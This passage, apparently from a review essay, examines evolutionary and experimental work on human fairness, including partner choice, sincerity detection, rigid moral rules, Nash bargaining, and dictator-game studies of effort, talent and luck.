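Robert Trivers had made a similar suggestion in 1971. Someone may make up for a misdeed out of guilt or because it is good policy. The person who acts from policy may cheat next time if the victim is unlikely to find out or to survive. Trivers therefore expected selection to favour distrust of people who do good without the emotions that normally go with it. Baumard and colleagues agree, but they differ from older theories of reciprocity, in which moral feeling motivates people to give in the first place. In their view, when people can choose their partners, selfish motives are already a reason to give, and moral feeling makes people reliable in the cases where those motives would fail.

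The economist Robert Frank developed the idea further in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He considered joint ventures in which each partner could cheat without risk of discovery. Two egoists would not start such a business, because each would know that the other would cheat. Two people who would feel too guilty to cheat could start it and profit, if each could recognise this trait in the other. They forgo the gains from cheating, but their guilt gives them access to partnerships that egoists cannot have.

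Frank also considered what happens if recognising honest people takes effort. When almost everyone is honest, checking is not worthwhile, so cheats do well and spread. Once cheats are common, it becomes worth checking again and honest people find one another, so the population settles at a mixture of the two. Frank's reasoning therefore does not imply that sincerity will replace calculation altogether, which fits the fact that sociopaths still exist.

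### Can people tell who is sincere?

*The survival of the kindest* (Pradel, 2008) reports a study in which judges watched silent 20-second video clips of strangers and estimated how much each had given away in a dictator game. The estimates were better than chance, and those for people who had given nothing differed significantly from those for people who had given 10, 20 or 30 euros.

Another study in the same thesis, which Baumard and colleagues cite as evidence for their account, tested people who knew each other, 122 pupils from six secondary school classes in Germany. Each pupil decided how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous classmate. Then, without warning, they had to guess what their classmates had decided, and again they did better than chance. They were most accurate about their friends and about classmates they disliked. When two pupils had no opinion of each other, their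 guesses were no better than chance. Generous pupils also tended to have generous friends.

An anonymous dictator game can separate Ann, who would share, from Bob, who would keep everything, if Bob feels sure that nobody will know. The pupils may not have felt sure. Vernarelli (2016), in *Predicting Altruistic Behavior and Assessing Homophily*, notes that they sat in a circle while deciding and knew that the money would go to someone in their own class. Nobody handed over any money at the time, and a week later the researchers drew lots to decide which half of the pupils would have their decisions carried out. A pupil like Bob might have given something in case others found out. The classmates may therefore have been predicting how generous people were in public, which they had been able to observe for years.

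Brent Simpson and colleagues got the opposite result in 2014. In one of their three studies, participants each brought a friend and predicted how the friend and a stranger would behave. The predictions mostly followed the participants' own choices and were no better than chance. None of the three studies found that altruistic people were more likely than others to have altruistic friends.

Vernarelli tried to settle the matter with 30 members of a student sorority in the United States. Each received an envelope of ten one-dollar bills and privately took out as much as she wanted to keep. The rest went to an anonymous student outside the sorority, and the researchers could not connect any envelope with a name. The members then stood up one at a time while the others wrote down how much they thought she had left in the envelope. Members could predict one another's choices, and closer friends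 predicted more accurately. As in the studies by Simpson and colleagues, generous members did not seek out generous friends.

These conditions are closer to the private situation in which Ann and Bob would act differently, so the result gives some support to the claim about detection, though from a small and unusual group. It is less clear whether people use this ability to pick their partners. Simpson and colleagues expected no sorting among friends, because people who will see each other for years have good reason to treat each other well, whatever they are like towards strangers. A defender of the partner-choice account could reply that friendship is a poor test, because people choose friends for their company as well as their honesty, and might be more careful about sincerity when choosing someone to share work or money with.

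### When excuses are easy to fake

If Bob could imitate Ann's manner without losing anything, he would, and choosers would learn nothing from it. Ann would still avoid Bob's mistakes, but she would lose the advantage of being recognisable. Choosers would do better to rely on behaviour that Bob would lose too much by imitating. The same difficulty arises with AI systems that may only appear trustworthy.

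In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) ask why people who can judge each situation on its merits so often adopt rules that allow no exceptions. An Oxford college once put up a sign asking people to keep off the grass unless they had a good reason, but most such signs list no exceptions. The University of Zurich's *New publication* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gross, which similarly contrasts a police officer who ignores a speeding driver's reasons with a teacher who extends a deadline for a student with a good explanation.

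In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to something that benefits everybody else. The others normally gain more from a contribution than the contributor loses. Some people face a hardship, such as an illness, that makes their loss greater than the others' gain, so the group would be better off if they did not contribute. Everyone can see who contributed, but some of those who hold back without a hardship pass as hardship cases.

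Afterwards each person meets a series of strangers, who decide whether to trust them. A stranger gains if the person repays the trust and loses if the person cheats. People differ in patience, meaning how much weight they give to future gains. Patient people repay trust because doing so leads others to trust them later, while impatient people cheat.

Two kinds of norm can last in this model. Under a flexible norm, strangers trust people who contributed and people who seem to have had a good excuse for not contributing. Under a rigid norm, they trust only those who contributed. Easy faking can undermine the flexible norm, but the norm can work when nobody can fake an excuse. Suppose 60 out of 100 people are patient enough to repay trust, and trusting a group is worthwhile if at least half its members repay it. If hardship strikes 20 people at random, we would expect 12 of them to be trustworthy.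 Without faking, these 20 are the only people with excuses, so strangers should trust people with excuses because 60 percent of them will repay it.

Now suppose that 30 of the 100 would rather not contribute even in normal times, and that a quarter of false excuses succeed. Of these 30, 24 face no hardship, and 6 of those 24 have a false excuse accepted. That makes 26 people with an accepted excuse, of whom still only 12, or 46 percent, are trustworthy. Strangers do better to distrust everyone with an accepted excuse, including those who really were ill.

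Once excuses no longer work on strangers, some of the people who had been faking them start to contribute. Very patient people contribute even in hardship, which is wasteful. With the illustrative values Lie-Panis and colleagues use, a person who contributes during hardship loses 2 units and brings the others only 0.75. But cooperation survives where the flexible norm would collapse. If people become too impatient, neither norm works, because even those who contribute will often cheat later.

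Rules should therefore be strictest where excuses are hard to check or trust is low. Lie-Panis and colleagues point out that people often give a seat on public transport to women in late pregnancy, but usually not to women in early pregnancy, who may need it just as much. They also expect people to be more flexible with family than with strangers. These examples fit the model, but they were familiar before it existed, and the paper contains no new data.

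Lie-Panis and colleagues also mention that many hunting societies give set portions of a kill to whoever spotted the animal, whoever struck it first and whoever owns the harpoon, regardless of who contributed most that day. This might explain some of the meat sharing that does not fit the simulations of proportional shares, since people can usually agree on who threw the first harpoon even when they dispute who worked hardest. However, the model concerns excuses for not contributing, and someone would have to extend it to the division of meat before it could support this explanation.

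### When reputation is too weak

A rigid rule is of little use if people can break it unseen. Villagers in rural Japan shared forests that each could profit from overusing, and offenders were hard to catch. The villagers hired guards, called detectives, to find and fine them. But a detective could take bribes, so the villagers apparently now had to trust the detectives instead of each other.

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024), in *The social leverage effect*, argue that reputation could keep the detectives honest even though it was too weak to protect the forest directly. Villagers could watch a few detectives much more closely than a whole forest, and a detective who abused the job would lose a valuable reputation.

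Their model again has patient and impatient people, who can either repay a stranger's trust or cheat. On average, each person meets a stranger in half of the rounds and can contribute to an institution in the other half. The institution uses the contributions to reward people who repay trust, fine those who cheat, or improve monitoring. Contributors get nothing back except a better reputation.

Suppose that being trusted is worth 2 units and repaying trust costs 0.3. Others find out what a person did only a quarter of the time, and there is an even chance that the person will meet a stranger in the next round. A good reputation is then worth at most

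¼ × ½ × 2 = 0.25

in the next round, which is less than the cost of 0.3. Nobody repays trust, however patient they are, so nobody trusts anyone.

Contributing to the institution costs only 0.1, and others find out about it three quarters of the time. The same calculation gives a reputational benefit of about 0.75, so all but the most impatient people contribute. If four in five contribute, and the institution produces three units of incentives from each unit it receives, it has 0.24 units to use for every meeting with a stranger. If half of this goes to fines, cheating costs 0.12 units more than before. If the other half goes to monitoring, the chance that others find out rises from 25 to 65 percent. In the model, anyone who values the next round at least about 30 percent as much as the present one will now repay trust.

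The multiplication by three is important, because the institution hardly increased cooperation when Lie-Panis and colleagues assumed that it turned each unit into only a third of a unit of incentives. Even an efficient institution left people slightly worse off when they were very patient and cooperation was easy, because they contributed to monitoring they did not need. The model also assumes that contributing always takes fewer resources than repaying trust and is always easier to observe, and that nobody can exploit the institution for their own advantage. An official who secretly takes bribes violates both assumptions.

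Lie-Panis and colleagues cite evidence that institutions work best where people are already cooperative. Across 23 societies, people in places with better institutions were more honest when nobody was enforcing honesty. In Italy, Robert Putnam and colleagues found that participation in groups such as sports clubs and choral societies best predicted how well a regional government worked. Both findings fit the model, but they also fit the idea that good institutions make people more honest.

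Neither of these models contains anyone like Ann. The people who honour trust do so because they are patient and calculate that it will benefit them, so a stranger who trusts them is relying on their patience. Lie-Panis and colleagues describe patience in the 2024 model as a measure of people's intrinsic motivation to cooperate, but they define this motivation as a willingness to give something up now for benefits later, which Bob could have as well. In the 2026 paper, they suggest that people may insist on a rule without thinking it right in itself, because they sense that strictness keeps cooperation going. Both models help to explain how a society can depend on reputation when temptation is strong and information is poor, but they do not add support for the claim that selection made people care about fairness for its own sake.

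### What would a fair-minded person count as fair?

Even if Ann cares about fairness, she has to know which division is fair. The simulations of proportional shares settle this only when the partners' contributions simply add together. The tracker could earn 2 units with another tracker, and the archer could earn 1 unit with another archer, but together they make 4. The simulations don't settle who should get the extra unit.

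In 2022, André and colleagues proposed a general rule for such cases. In a simple model with two players, they show that selection leads people who must weigh immediate gain against looking like a good investment to choose the division that maximises the generalised Nash product. The name comes from the mathematician John Nash, who used an earlier version of the formula in 1950 to describe how two rational people would settle a bargain. In the usual notation of bargaining theory, with letters to suit this example, the product is

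(*x* − *a*)ʷ × (*y* − *b*)¹⁻ʷ.

Here *x* is what the tracker gets from the joint hunt and *y* is what the archer gets, while *a* and *b* are what they would have without the agreement, 2 and 1 respectively. Each bracket is therefore one hunter's gain from hunting together. The exponent *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the tracker's gain, and 1 − *w* is the weight of the archer's.

If both gains count equally, *w* is one half, and the best division maximises the product of the two gains.

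| Tracker gets | Archer gets | Product of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

The rule gives the tracker 2.5 units and the archer 1.5, so they share the extra unit equally. The product of their gains is zero if they divide all 4 units equally, because the tracker would gain nothing by coming along, and it is also zero if the tracker takes the entire extra unit. If the tracker had 2.25 units, taking another 0.05 would raise the tracker's gain by 20 percent and reduce the archer's by only about 7 percent. Once the tracker has more than 2.5 units, taking any more would reduce the archer's gain by a larger percentage than it raised the tracker's.

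André and colleagues infer from their two-player model that people's moral sense works out this kind of bargain in every area of social life, which is a large step. The model concerns how people look to others, so it explains why they would follow the rule when their reputation is at stake. Explaining why Ann follows it in private still requires the earlier argument that calculating is risky and that others can detect motives. The wish to look like a good investment could also push people beyond a fair share, as Roberts (2013) suggests in *Competitive morality*, which applies competitive altruism to moral conduct.

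How much the formula predicts depends on the weights. Two interchangeable people should divide their gains equally, since there is no reason to give either more weight. The tracker and the archer are not interchangeable, so their weights can differ. If *w* is two thirds, the tracker gets about 2.67 units and the archer 1.33, which satisfies Aristotle's rule because it matches the two-to-one ratio of their earnings elsewhere. If *w* is 0.9, the tracker gets 2.9 units and the archer 1.1. Almost any division that leaves both better off maximises the product for some value of *w*, so researchers must establish the weights independently before testing the rule against what people do.

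## How do people share when they can choose their partners?

If the freedom to change partners makes people share fairly, laboratory experiments should show it. Researchers can control who may choose whom and what each person could get elsewhere, and observe how people divide real money. At first sight, the results count against the partner-choice account, because people who compete to be chosen often give away more than a fair share, and the people they compete for often keep more than a fair share.

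### Competing to look generous

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in Barclay and Willer's *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (2007). *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (2024), which reports similar competition in chimpanzees, describes the method. Two adults each contributed between $0 and $10, and the experimenters doubled the contributions. One of the two then played a second game with a third person, who had not played the first. In one condition the third person chose which of them it would be, and in the other two the choice was random.

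People tend to be more generous when somebody is watching, whether or not that person can choose them, so the effect of choice has to be separated from the effect of being watched. Contributions were higher when a newcomer could choose a partner based on what each person had contributed than when the newcomer only learned the amounts. Competitive altruism, in which people give more than their rivals in order to be chosen, would produce this difference.

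Other experiments suggest that such generosity benefits the giver. In *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (2006), Hardy and Van Vugt had groups play games in which each member could benefit either themselves or the group. When contributions were public, the most generous members gained the highest status, and others most often preferred them as partners. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021) extends this to reputations known only from hearsay. Cooperation rose when players could be selected, and cooperators sent more honest messages about others than defectors did.

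The escalation does not always appear. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022), third parties invested no more when others could choose them than when others could only see what they did. The paper suggests that this is because being chosen was worth less than in the 2007 experiment, where the chosen person went on to a game with new money in it. In the 2022 experiment, the chosen person depended on a new partner who was free to send nothing. *Kill them with kindness* (2026) adds that much of the evidence for competitive altruism comes from men, and that the evidence for women is mixed. The effect therefore seems to depend on who is competing and for what, as one would expect if people were weighing whether generosity was worth it.

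Gilbert Roberts, who had proposed the theory of competitive altruism in 1998, used it to criticise Baumard and colleagues in a 2013 commentary. Roberts agreed that partner choice was a key force and that mutualism could form the basis for a sense of fairness, but argued that moral behaviour can go further than fairness. In competitive altruism, individuals first build a reputation and then use it to get a partner. The theory assumes that individuals differ in how good they are as partners, that their public behaviour reliably predicts what they will do later, and that they pair up by mutual choice. Under these conditions, it can make sense to give a great deal while building a reputation, even to someone who will never return it, because the reward comes later from someone else. Roberts's example is charity, which people may well consider moral although the donor owes the recipient nothing.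 On this view, partner choice selects for displays of generosity, which need not stop at an equal split.

In their reply, Baumard and colleagues distinguish how much people cooperate from how they divide the proceeds. They accept that partner choice can increase how much people cooperate. Choosing between partners only matters if candidates differ in how cooperative they are, and in real populations they always do. Choosers therefore benefit from picking the most cooperative candidate, which puts pressure on people to become that candidate. Baumard and colleagues' own models concern how the proceeds are divided. For example, a hunter might work twice as hard as a partner in order to be chosen and still expect two thirds of the meat.

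This answers part of the objection. The players in Barclay and Willer's first game were deciding how much to put into a joint venture, so their competition raised the amount of cooperation but is little evidence of how people would divide what they had made. The reply does not apply to Roberts's charitable donor, who has produced nothing with the recipient, and it does not explain why people in experiments become too generous or too selfish when they are clearly dividing a sum of money.

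### Equal and unequal alternatives

Debove, André and Baumard took up this last problem in their 2015 experiment. They attributed it to unequal outside options: although people in such experiments can choose their partners, one side has better prospects elsewhere than the other. If two people with money to divide compete for one recipient, they will outbid each other, as boat owners do when they compete for a crew. If two would-be recipients compete for one divider, they will undercut each other, and the divider may keep nearly everything.

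To test this, Debove and colleagues had groups of four play a modified dictator game in three conditions, which differed in the players' outside options. Partner choice led to fair division only when these options were equal. Otherwise the shares were unequal, even with partner choice. Their agent-based simulations, in which many individuals each follow their own rule, and their mathematical analysis led to the same conclusion.

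This helps explain the 2007 result, in which two contributors were competing for one newcomer. Supply and demand would produce generosity in that position, and reversing the numbers could have produced stinginess. So the two results are compatible, and they fit the models, in which fairness requires similar prospects elsewhere as well as the freedom to choose.

*Decentralized Matching with Transfers* suggests that those prospects may not always have to be so similar. It combines an experiment on how people pair up and divide money with a model based on Rubinstein's theory of bargaining. In the model, the split depends on whether two people from different pairs could both gain by leaving their partners for each other. Suppose one pair earns $10 and another $20, and both split their money equally. Someone with $5 from the first pair and someone with $10 from the second could both gain only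 if they would earn more than $15 together. If they could earn only $12, neither can credibly threaten to leave, and the model predicts that both pairs will keep splitting equally as long as delays in bargaining are very short. If they could earn $18, at least one of their present partners has to accept less than half to keep them from leaving.

In this model, people can have different alternatives and still divide equally, provided that none of the alternatives is good enough to take. The equality comes from bargaining within each pair, where both sides can make offers. A dictator game has no such bargaining, so the division depends entirely on the outside options. The conclusion that division is fair *only* when outside options are equal therefore applies to situations like the one Debove and colleagues studied, and may be too strict for others.

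Partner choice can also make people's prospects less equal. Barclay cites research by Stallen and colleagues in which productive people paired up and shared their high earnings, while less productive people were left to pair with each other. The models of proportional shares predict this. Many people would call the result fair if the difference came from effort, but it is harder to call fair if the difference came from luck.

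### Is fairness just bargaining power?

Moral language may still be necessary even if shares depend so closely on alternatives. Two other commentators on the 2013 article, Peter DeScioli and Francesco Guala, pointed out that people often find market outcomes unfair. Many are indignant when a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm, although the customers' alternatives have got worse and the shop's bargaining power has risen.

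Baumard and colleagues answer that a good partner does not use every temporary advantage. The shop could charge more after a storm, and the customers could insist on paying less after a dry winter, but each side does better over the years with a partner who doesn't do this. Someone who exploits a temporary advantage is untrustworthy in much the same way as a cheat. The fair price therefore reflects the long-term relationship and the cost of making and transporting the shovels, rather than either side's bargaining position on a particular day.

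That is a reasonable account of the shovels, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2015 experiment. Giving one side better alternatives for the length of a session creates a temporary advantage, much as a snowstorm does. If people had a firm disposition not to exploit such advantages, they should have divided the money fairly in every condition, but they did not. A defender could plausibly say that the participants were strangers with no relationship to protect, or that they cared about fairness but cared about money more. The first reply, though, makes fairness look more like calculation than the account claims, since a sincere concern for fairness is supposed to apply among strangers too.

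More generally, it is hard to draw conclusions about evolution from such experiments. When outside options were equal, a participant with no interest in fairness could have made a fair offer by working out what the other person would accept, and so could someone who had learned to share at school. The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives, and that the incentives favour equal division under the conditions the theory specifies. The evolutionary simulations described earlier show that selection could produce the same pattern in individuals who calculate nothing, but neither result shows whether it did so in humans.

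Experiments can get somewhat closer to the question by looking for behaviour that current incentives do not explain. One way is to use anonymous games, in which sharing does not win anyone a partner. Another is to have people choose between a fair partner and a profitable one.

### Rich and stingy, or poor and fair?

The best partner is both able and willing to give. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, studied how people choose when they cannot have both. They recruited 788 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. About 300 were dictators, who received either $2.50 or $0.50 and could give another worker either 50 or 20 percent of it. The other 489 were choosers. Each chooser saw what two dictators had done and picked one of them, or neither, as the dictator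 for a second game in which the chooser would be the recipient.

Choosers could get more money from a stingy rich dictator than from a generous poor one. A rich dictator who gave 20 percent handed over 50 cents, twice as much as a poor one who gave half. But before the second game, the rich dictators could become poor and the poor ones rich. Half of the choosers knew that the chance of this was 10 percent ("stable" wealth), and the others knew that it was 50 percent ("unstable"). The table shows whom people picked and how much each candidate would give the chooser on average if dictators gave the same percentage again.

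| Candidates | Wealth | Rich one worth | Poor one worth | Chose rich | Chose poor | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fair | Stable | $1.15 | $0.35 | 79% | 9% | 13% |
| Both fair | Unstable | $0.75 | $0.75 | 33% | 21% | 46% |
| Both stingy | Stable | $0.46 | $0.14 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| Both stingy | Unstable | $0.30 | $0.30 | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| Rich and stingy, poor and fair | Stable | $0.46 | $0.35 | 37% | 49% | 13% |
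| Rich and stingy, poor and fair | Unstable | $0.30 | $0.75 | 12% | 74% | 14% |

When wealth was unstable, a large majority unsurprisingly chose the poor but fair dictator, who was worth more than twice as much. In the row above, where wealth was stable, the rich but stingy dictator was worth 11 cents more, yet 49 of the 86 choosers with a preference (57 percent) picked the fair one. That split could easily arise if people were choosing at random, so it does not establish that most people prefer fairness to money. But stinginess did put many people off a richer partner. When wealth was stable and both candidates were equally fair or equally stingy, between 84 and 90 percent of those with a preference chose the rich one, compared with 43 percent when the rich one was stingy and the poor one fair.

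The choosers may have given up even more than 11 cents, because about one dictator in ten gave a different percentage in the second game. If fair and stingy dictators were equally likely to change, the rich and stingy candidate was worth about 53 cents and the poor and fair one about 33. The choosers could not have known these exact values, but they were right to think that a dictator's fairness was mostly consistent from one game to the next.

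Raihani and Barclay doubt that the choosers miscalculated, because their choices followed the expected amounts in all the other conditions. They suggest that some choosers wanted to punish the stingy dictator. Nobody had told the choosers that a rejected dictator would play a second game anyway, so they may have thought they were depriving that person of a turn.

Another possibility is that people bring to the laboratory a habit that works well outside it. A real partner's wealth or skill is seldom as predictable as a 10 percent risk, and someone who gives half of a small sum will probably give half of a larger one later. Such a habit would fit the partner-choice account, but people could also have learned it from a lifetime of experience with friends and colleagues. The sums were also very small, and people who will pay 11 cents for a fair partner may not pay a month's wages. Raihani and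 Barclay note that larger differences in wealth or fairness could change the result.

The dictators did not know that anybody would choose among them, and 134 of the 298 gave half in the first game, so their fairness cannot have been a deliberate bid for partners. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the demand for fair partners, while the 2007 and 2015 experiments are about how people behave when they know that demand exists.

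### What a choice of partner reveals

Choosing a fair partner can mean giving up money. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, argue that selection could still favour it because the choice itself makes a good impression. Someone who picks a willing partner over a more able one shows that they expect the partnership to last long enough for them to benefit from the other's good will.

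Their model compares a cooperator and a cheat. Suppose that a cooperator gives up 1 unit per round to help its partner, that an able partner gives 5 units per round, and that a willing but less able partner gives 4. The cheat takes one round's benefit and gets nothing after that because the partner stops cooperating, so it always does better with the able partner, gaining 5 units instead of 4. The cooperator's gain also depends on how many rounds the partnership lasts. If partnerships last 4 rounds on average with the able partner and 6 with the willing one, the cooperator earns 4 × (5 − 1) = 16 units with the first and 6 × (4 − 1) = 18 with the second. Only a cooperator would choose the willing partner, so observers can take that choice as a sign that the chooser will cooperate.

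Dhaliwal and colleagues report nine experimental studies, seven of them preregistered (with plans recorded in advance). People who chose willing partners over able ones gave more in a dictator game and scored lower on Machiavellianism, a measure of how readily someone manipulates others. Observers judged them more moral and were more likely to want them as partners. Even people who had picked the able partner preferred others who picked the willing one. This preference may help explain why people say they value kindness in friends and colleagues more than their choices suggest.

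The signalling theory requires that people who choose willing partners tend to be more generous, and that the signal is not worth imitating for cheats. Dhaliwal and colleagues argue that cheats would gain little from it, because their partnerships and reputations soon collapse anyway. That depends on how fast news of the cheating spreads. In a large city, or online, a cheat might make a good impression by choosing a willing partner in public, then exploit several people before anyone warned the others. The model does not settle this, since it leaves out the benefits of being seen to choose well and, as its makers say, is only a proof of concept. Signalling also cannot directly explain the choices in Raihani and Barclay's experiment, because the choosers were anonymous and had nobody to impress. It could explain them only indirectly, if the choosers had a general preference that benefits them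 in more public settings.

The model also assumes that partnerships with willing people last. But the partner-choice account relies on easy switching to produce fair shares, and easy switching tends to make partnerships shorter. Barclay (2025) shows mathematically, in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, that people also have less reason to protect a partner from harm when they can easily replace that partner.

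Suppose a partnership is worth 10 more units to you if it continues. Your partner is in trouble and has a 50 percent chance of coming through, which you can raise to 80 percent by giving up 2 units. If you have no other possible partner, your help is worth 30 percent of 10, or 3 units, so giving it leaves you better off on average even if nobody finds out. If you instead have an even chance of replacing a lost partner with someone just as good, losing this one is only half as bad. Your help is then worth 1.5 units, which is less than the 2 you give up, so helping leaves you worse off on average.

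If others can see what you do and will refuse to cooperate with anyone who abandons a partner, the effect reverses. Helping then preserves an average of 8 units if your partner has no possible replacement and 9 if there is one, because a bad reputation would lose you the replacement too. These figures don't subtract what you give up to help. In Barclay's model, partner choice usually encourages help when others can see it and discourages it otherwise.

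The model is about rescuing a partner, not dividing money, and none of its agents cares about fairness for its own sake. But it bears on the argument that competition for partners would make people sincerely fair. Easy switching between partners may produce people who are generous only when others are watching, if others cannot detect private motives or lapses. Researchers cannot distinguish such people from fair ones in experiments where participants know that others will judge them.

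### Do children want fair partners?

If a preference for fair partners were part of normal human development, we would expect children to show it. Prétôt, Gonzalez and McAuliffe (2020), in *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game*, tested 143 children aged six to nine in the Boston area. Each child chose between pairs of absent partners, knowing only how each had responded to an allocation of sweets. The partners were real children who had earlier accepted or rejected an allocation between themselves and another child. Accepting gave both children their sweets, and rejecting left both with nothing. Depending on the condition, the allocation was one sweet each, one for the decider and four for the other child, or four for the decider and one for the other.

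Prétôt and colleagues were most interested in children who reject an unfair advantage. A child who turns down four sweets because another would get only one gives up a lot, and should make an excellent partner. The researchers predicted that eight- and nine-year-olds would prefer such partners, but the children overwhelmingly preferred those who had accepted the sweets. After each choice, the children played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the partner they had picked, either taking one sweet for themselves or giving the partner three. They tended to take the sweet whichever partner they had picked, although they expected their partners to be more cooperative than they were themselves.

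The children may still have cared about fairness. The rejecting partner had prevented an unequal outcome by making sure that nobody got anything, so the other child lost a sweet. In the partner-choice account, a fair partner is valuable because they leave you with a decent share. A partner who destroys the sweets leaves you worse off than a greedy one does, so avoiding such a partner largely fits the account. The experiment separated a dislike of inequality from an interest in good partners, and the children's choices followed the interest in good partners.

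A closer test lets children choose between people who divide things. Prétôt and colleagues cite studies in which infants of 13 to 17 months preferred to accept a toy from someone who had distributed resources equally. Six- to eight-year-olds also preferred equal distributors when the resources went to other people, but in a competitive setting they preferred distributors who favoured them.

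## Do people's judgments of fairness match the predictions?

If competition for partners shaped the sense of fairness, people should find certain divisions, favours and punishments fair even when they are not choosing a partner. Baumard and colleagues predict that people will think it fair to share the proceeds of joint work in proportion to each person's contribution. They also predict that people will feel they owe help when it benefits the recipient much more than it burdens the helper, but not when it achieves little and burdens the helper greatly. Finally, they predict that people will want punishment to be in proportion to the wrong, only severe enough to restore a fair balance.

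People with other concerns would judge differently. Someone who cared only about equality would ignore contributions. Someone who wanted to maximize total welfare would give the needy far more than most people think they owe, and someone who wanted only to deter crime would reserve the harshest punishments for the offences that are easiest to get away with.

### When someone has earned the money

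In an ordinary dictator game, the money comes from the experimenter for no stated reason, so the players have to guess who has a right to it. Baumard and colleagues think this is why dictators differ so much in how much they give. Some see a windfall that belongs to both players and divide it equally, while others think money handed to them is theirs to keep. Researchers can remove some of the guesswork by having one player earn the money first.

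In another part of their 2002 study, Cherry and colleagues had dictators take a quiz and earn $10 or $40 depending on how well they did, while the recipients had no chance to earn anything. Of the dictators who had earned $10, 79 percent gave nothing, compared with 19 percent in the ordinary version of the game. For $40, the figures were 70 and 15 percent. Earning the money clearly made dictators less likely to share it, but it might only have given them a good excuse for keeping it.

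That kind of excuse cannot explain why dictators give more when the recipient has earned the money. In a 2008 experiment by Oxoby and Spraggon, participants took a 20-question exam that paid 10 Canadian dollars for up to 8 correct answers, $20 for 9 to 14, and $40 for 15 or more. Dictators gave away 20 percent on average when chance determined the sum, nothing when they had earned it themselves, and more than half when the recipient had earned it. The most common offer was $30 (75 percent) to recipients who had earned $40, and $10 (half) to those who had earned $20. In both cases, this was exactly what the recipient had earned above the $10 that everybody would get even without answering any questions.

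The dictators who made these offers kept the guaranteed $10 for themselves. Baumard and colleagues suggest that they felt entitled to it because of their role. Self-interest explains keeping the $10 just as well, but it cannot explain why they gave up the other $30.

In most joint work, both people contribute something. Frohlich and colleagues (2004) had dictators and recipients correct spelling errors in a text, for a dollar per error, and then told each dictator how much of the total each person had earned. Of the 73 dictators, 30 left the recipient exactly what the recipient had earned. The experiment also tested an influential model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which people want money for themselves and dislike unequal outcomes. Such people would never give away more than half, because they would both lose money and create inequality. Yet 8 of the 35 dictators who had corrected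 fewer errors than their partner did give away more than half. The other 27 kept at least half although their partner had done more of the work, so dictators often put self-interest or a preference for equal shares ahead of rewarding contributions.

### Effort, talent and luck

People do not think every reason for contributing more than others deserves a reward. Cappelen and colleagues (2007) paid participants to copy a text into a computer. The value of each participant's output depended on how long they chose to work, how many correct words they typed per minute, and a randomly assigned price per word. Participants then divided the joint earnings.

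| Why one person's work was worth more | Participants who found it fair to reward this |
|---|---|
| Longer working time | almost 80% |
| Faster typing | almost 70% |
| A higher price per word | about 20% |

The typing speed matters most for the theory. Some philosophers hold that people deserve a reward only for what they choose, which would include how long they work but not a talent for typing. The partner-choice account predicts that people will reward both, because a fast typist is a more useful partner whatever the reason for the speed. The judgments of most participants matched this prediction, though those of nearly a third did not.

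In another experiment, from 2010, each participant received 300 Norwegian kroner and decided how much to invest. Chance then determined whether the investment doubled or quadrupled. Suppose that Anna invests 300 kroner, which double to 600, and Bjørn invests 100, which quadruple to 400. They can divide the total of 1,000 kroner in at least three ways.

| Rule | Anna | Bjørn |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 500 | 500 |
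| In proportion to investment | 750 | 250 |
| In proportion to earnings, luck included | 600 | 400 |

Dividing by investment, the rule Baumard and colleagues expect, was the most common choice, but only 43 percent of participants used it.

Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden, who took part in this research, wrote a commentary on the 2013 article. They call people who follow the three rules egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians, and consistently find some of each. Between 20 and 30 percent are libertarians, who accept even inequalities that come from pure luck. Cappelen and Tungodden think the partner-choice account should predict many more. When people can change partners easily, they have to give a partner what that partner's contribution is worth, and a contribution is worth the same whether it comes from hard work or from a lucky rate of return. So it seems that a true market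 for partners should have made everyone a libertarian.

Baumard and colleagues reply that people can apply the same idea of fairness to different views of what they are doing together. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Gerald Cohen, friends on a camping trip normally share their pots, fish and coffee without keeping accounts, but they could also charge each other for the use of a potato knife. Similarly, participants who see an experiment as a communal activity will divide equally, those who see it as a joint venture will reward contributions, and those who see it as a market will let everyone keep what they earned.

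This explains how people could disagree, but not why most of them refuse to reward luck. The 2013 article contains a better answer in its discussion of random inequality. Most people dislike risk, so they would rather join a partner who will even out the effects of luck. If Anna and Bjørn each plan to invest 100 kroner and know that one of them, chosen at random, will get the high rate, they can agree to take 300 each. Without that agreement, each has an even chance of 200 or 400, and most people would probably prefer the certain 300.

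That argument works only if they agree before they know who will be lucky. Once Bjørn has the high rate, he does better with another lucky investor. If he had it for life, he could insist on a larger share, as the talented hunter can. So the account should predict that people reward lasting advantages and ignore passing ones, wherever they came from. This fits the results, because a talent for typing lasts longer than a price that an experimenter assigns for one session. A stricter test would give some participants a lucky rate over many partnerships. The account would then predict that people come to accept the rate as a reason for larger shares.

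### Do all societies share one sense of fairness?

Baumard and colleagues claim that people everywhere have the same sense of fairness, and that they disagree because their beliefs or circumstances differ. For example, Europeans tend to favour redistributing wealth more than Americans do. Surveys they cite found that 54 percent of Europeans but only 30 percent of Americans believed that luck determines income, although social mobility was similar on both continents. Someone who thinks the poor have had bad luck and someone who thinks they have not made an effort can reach opposite conclusions from the same principle.

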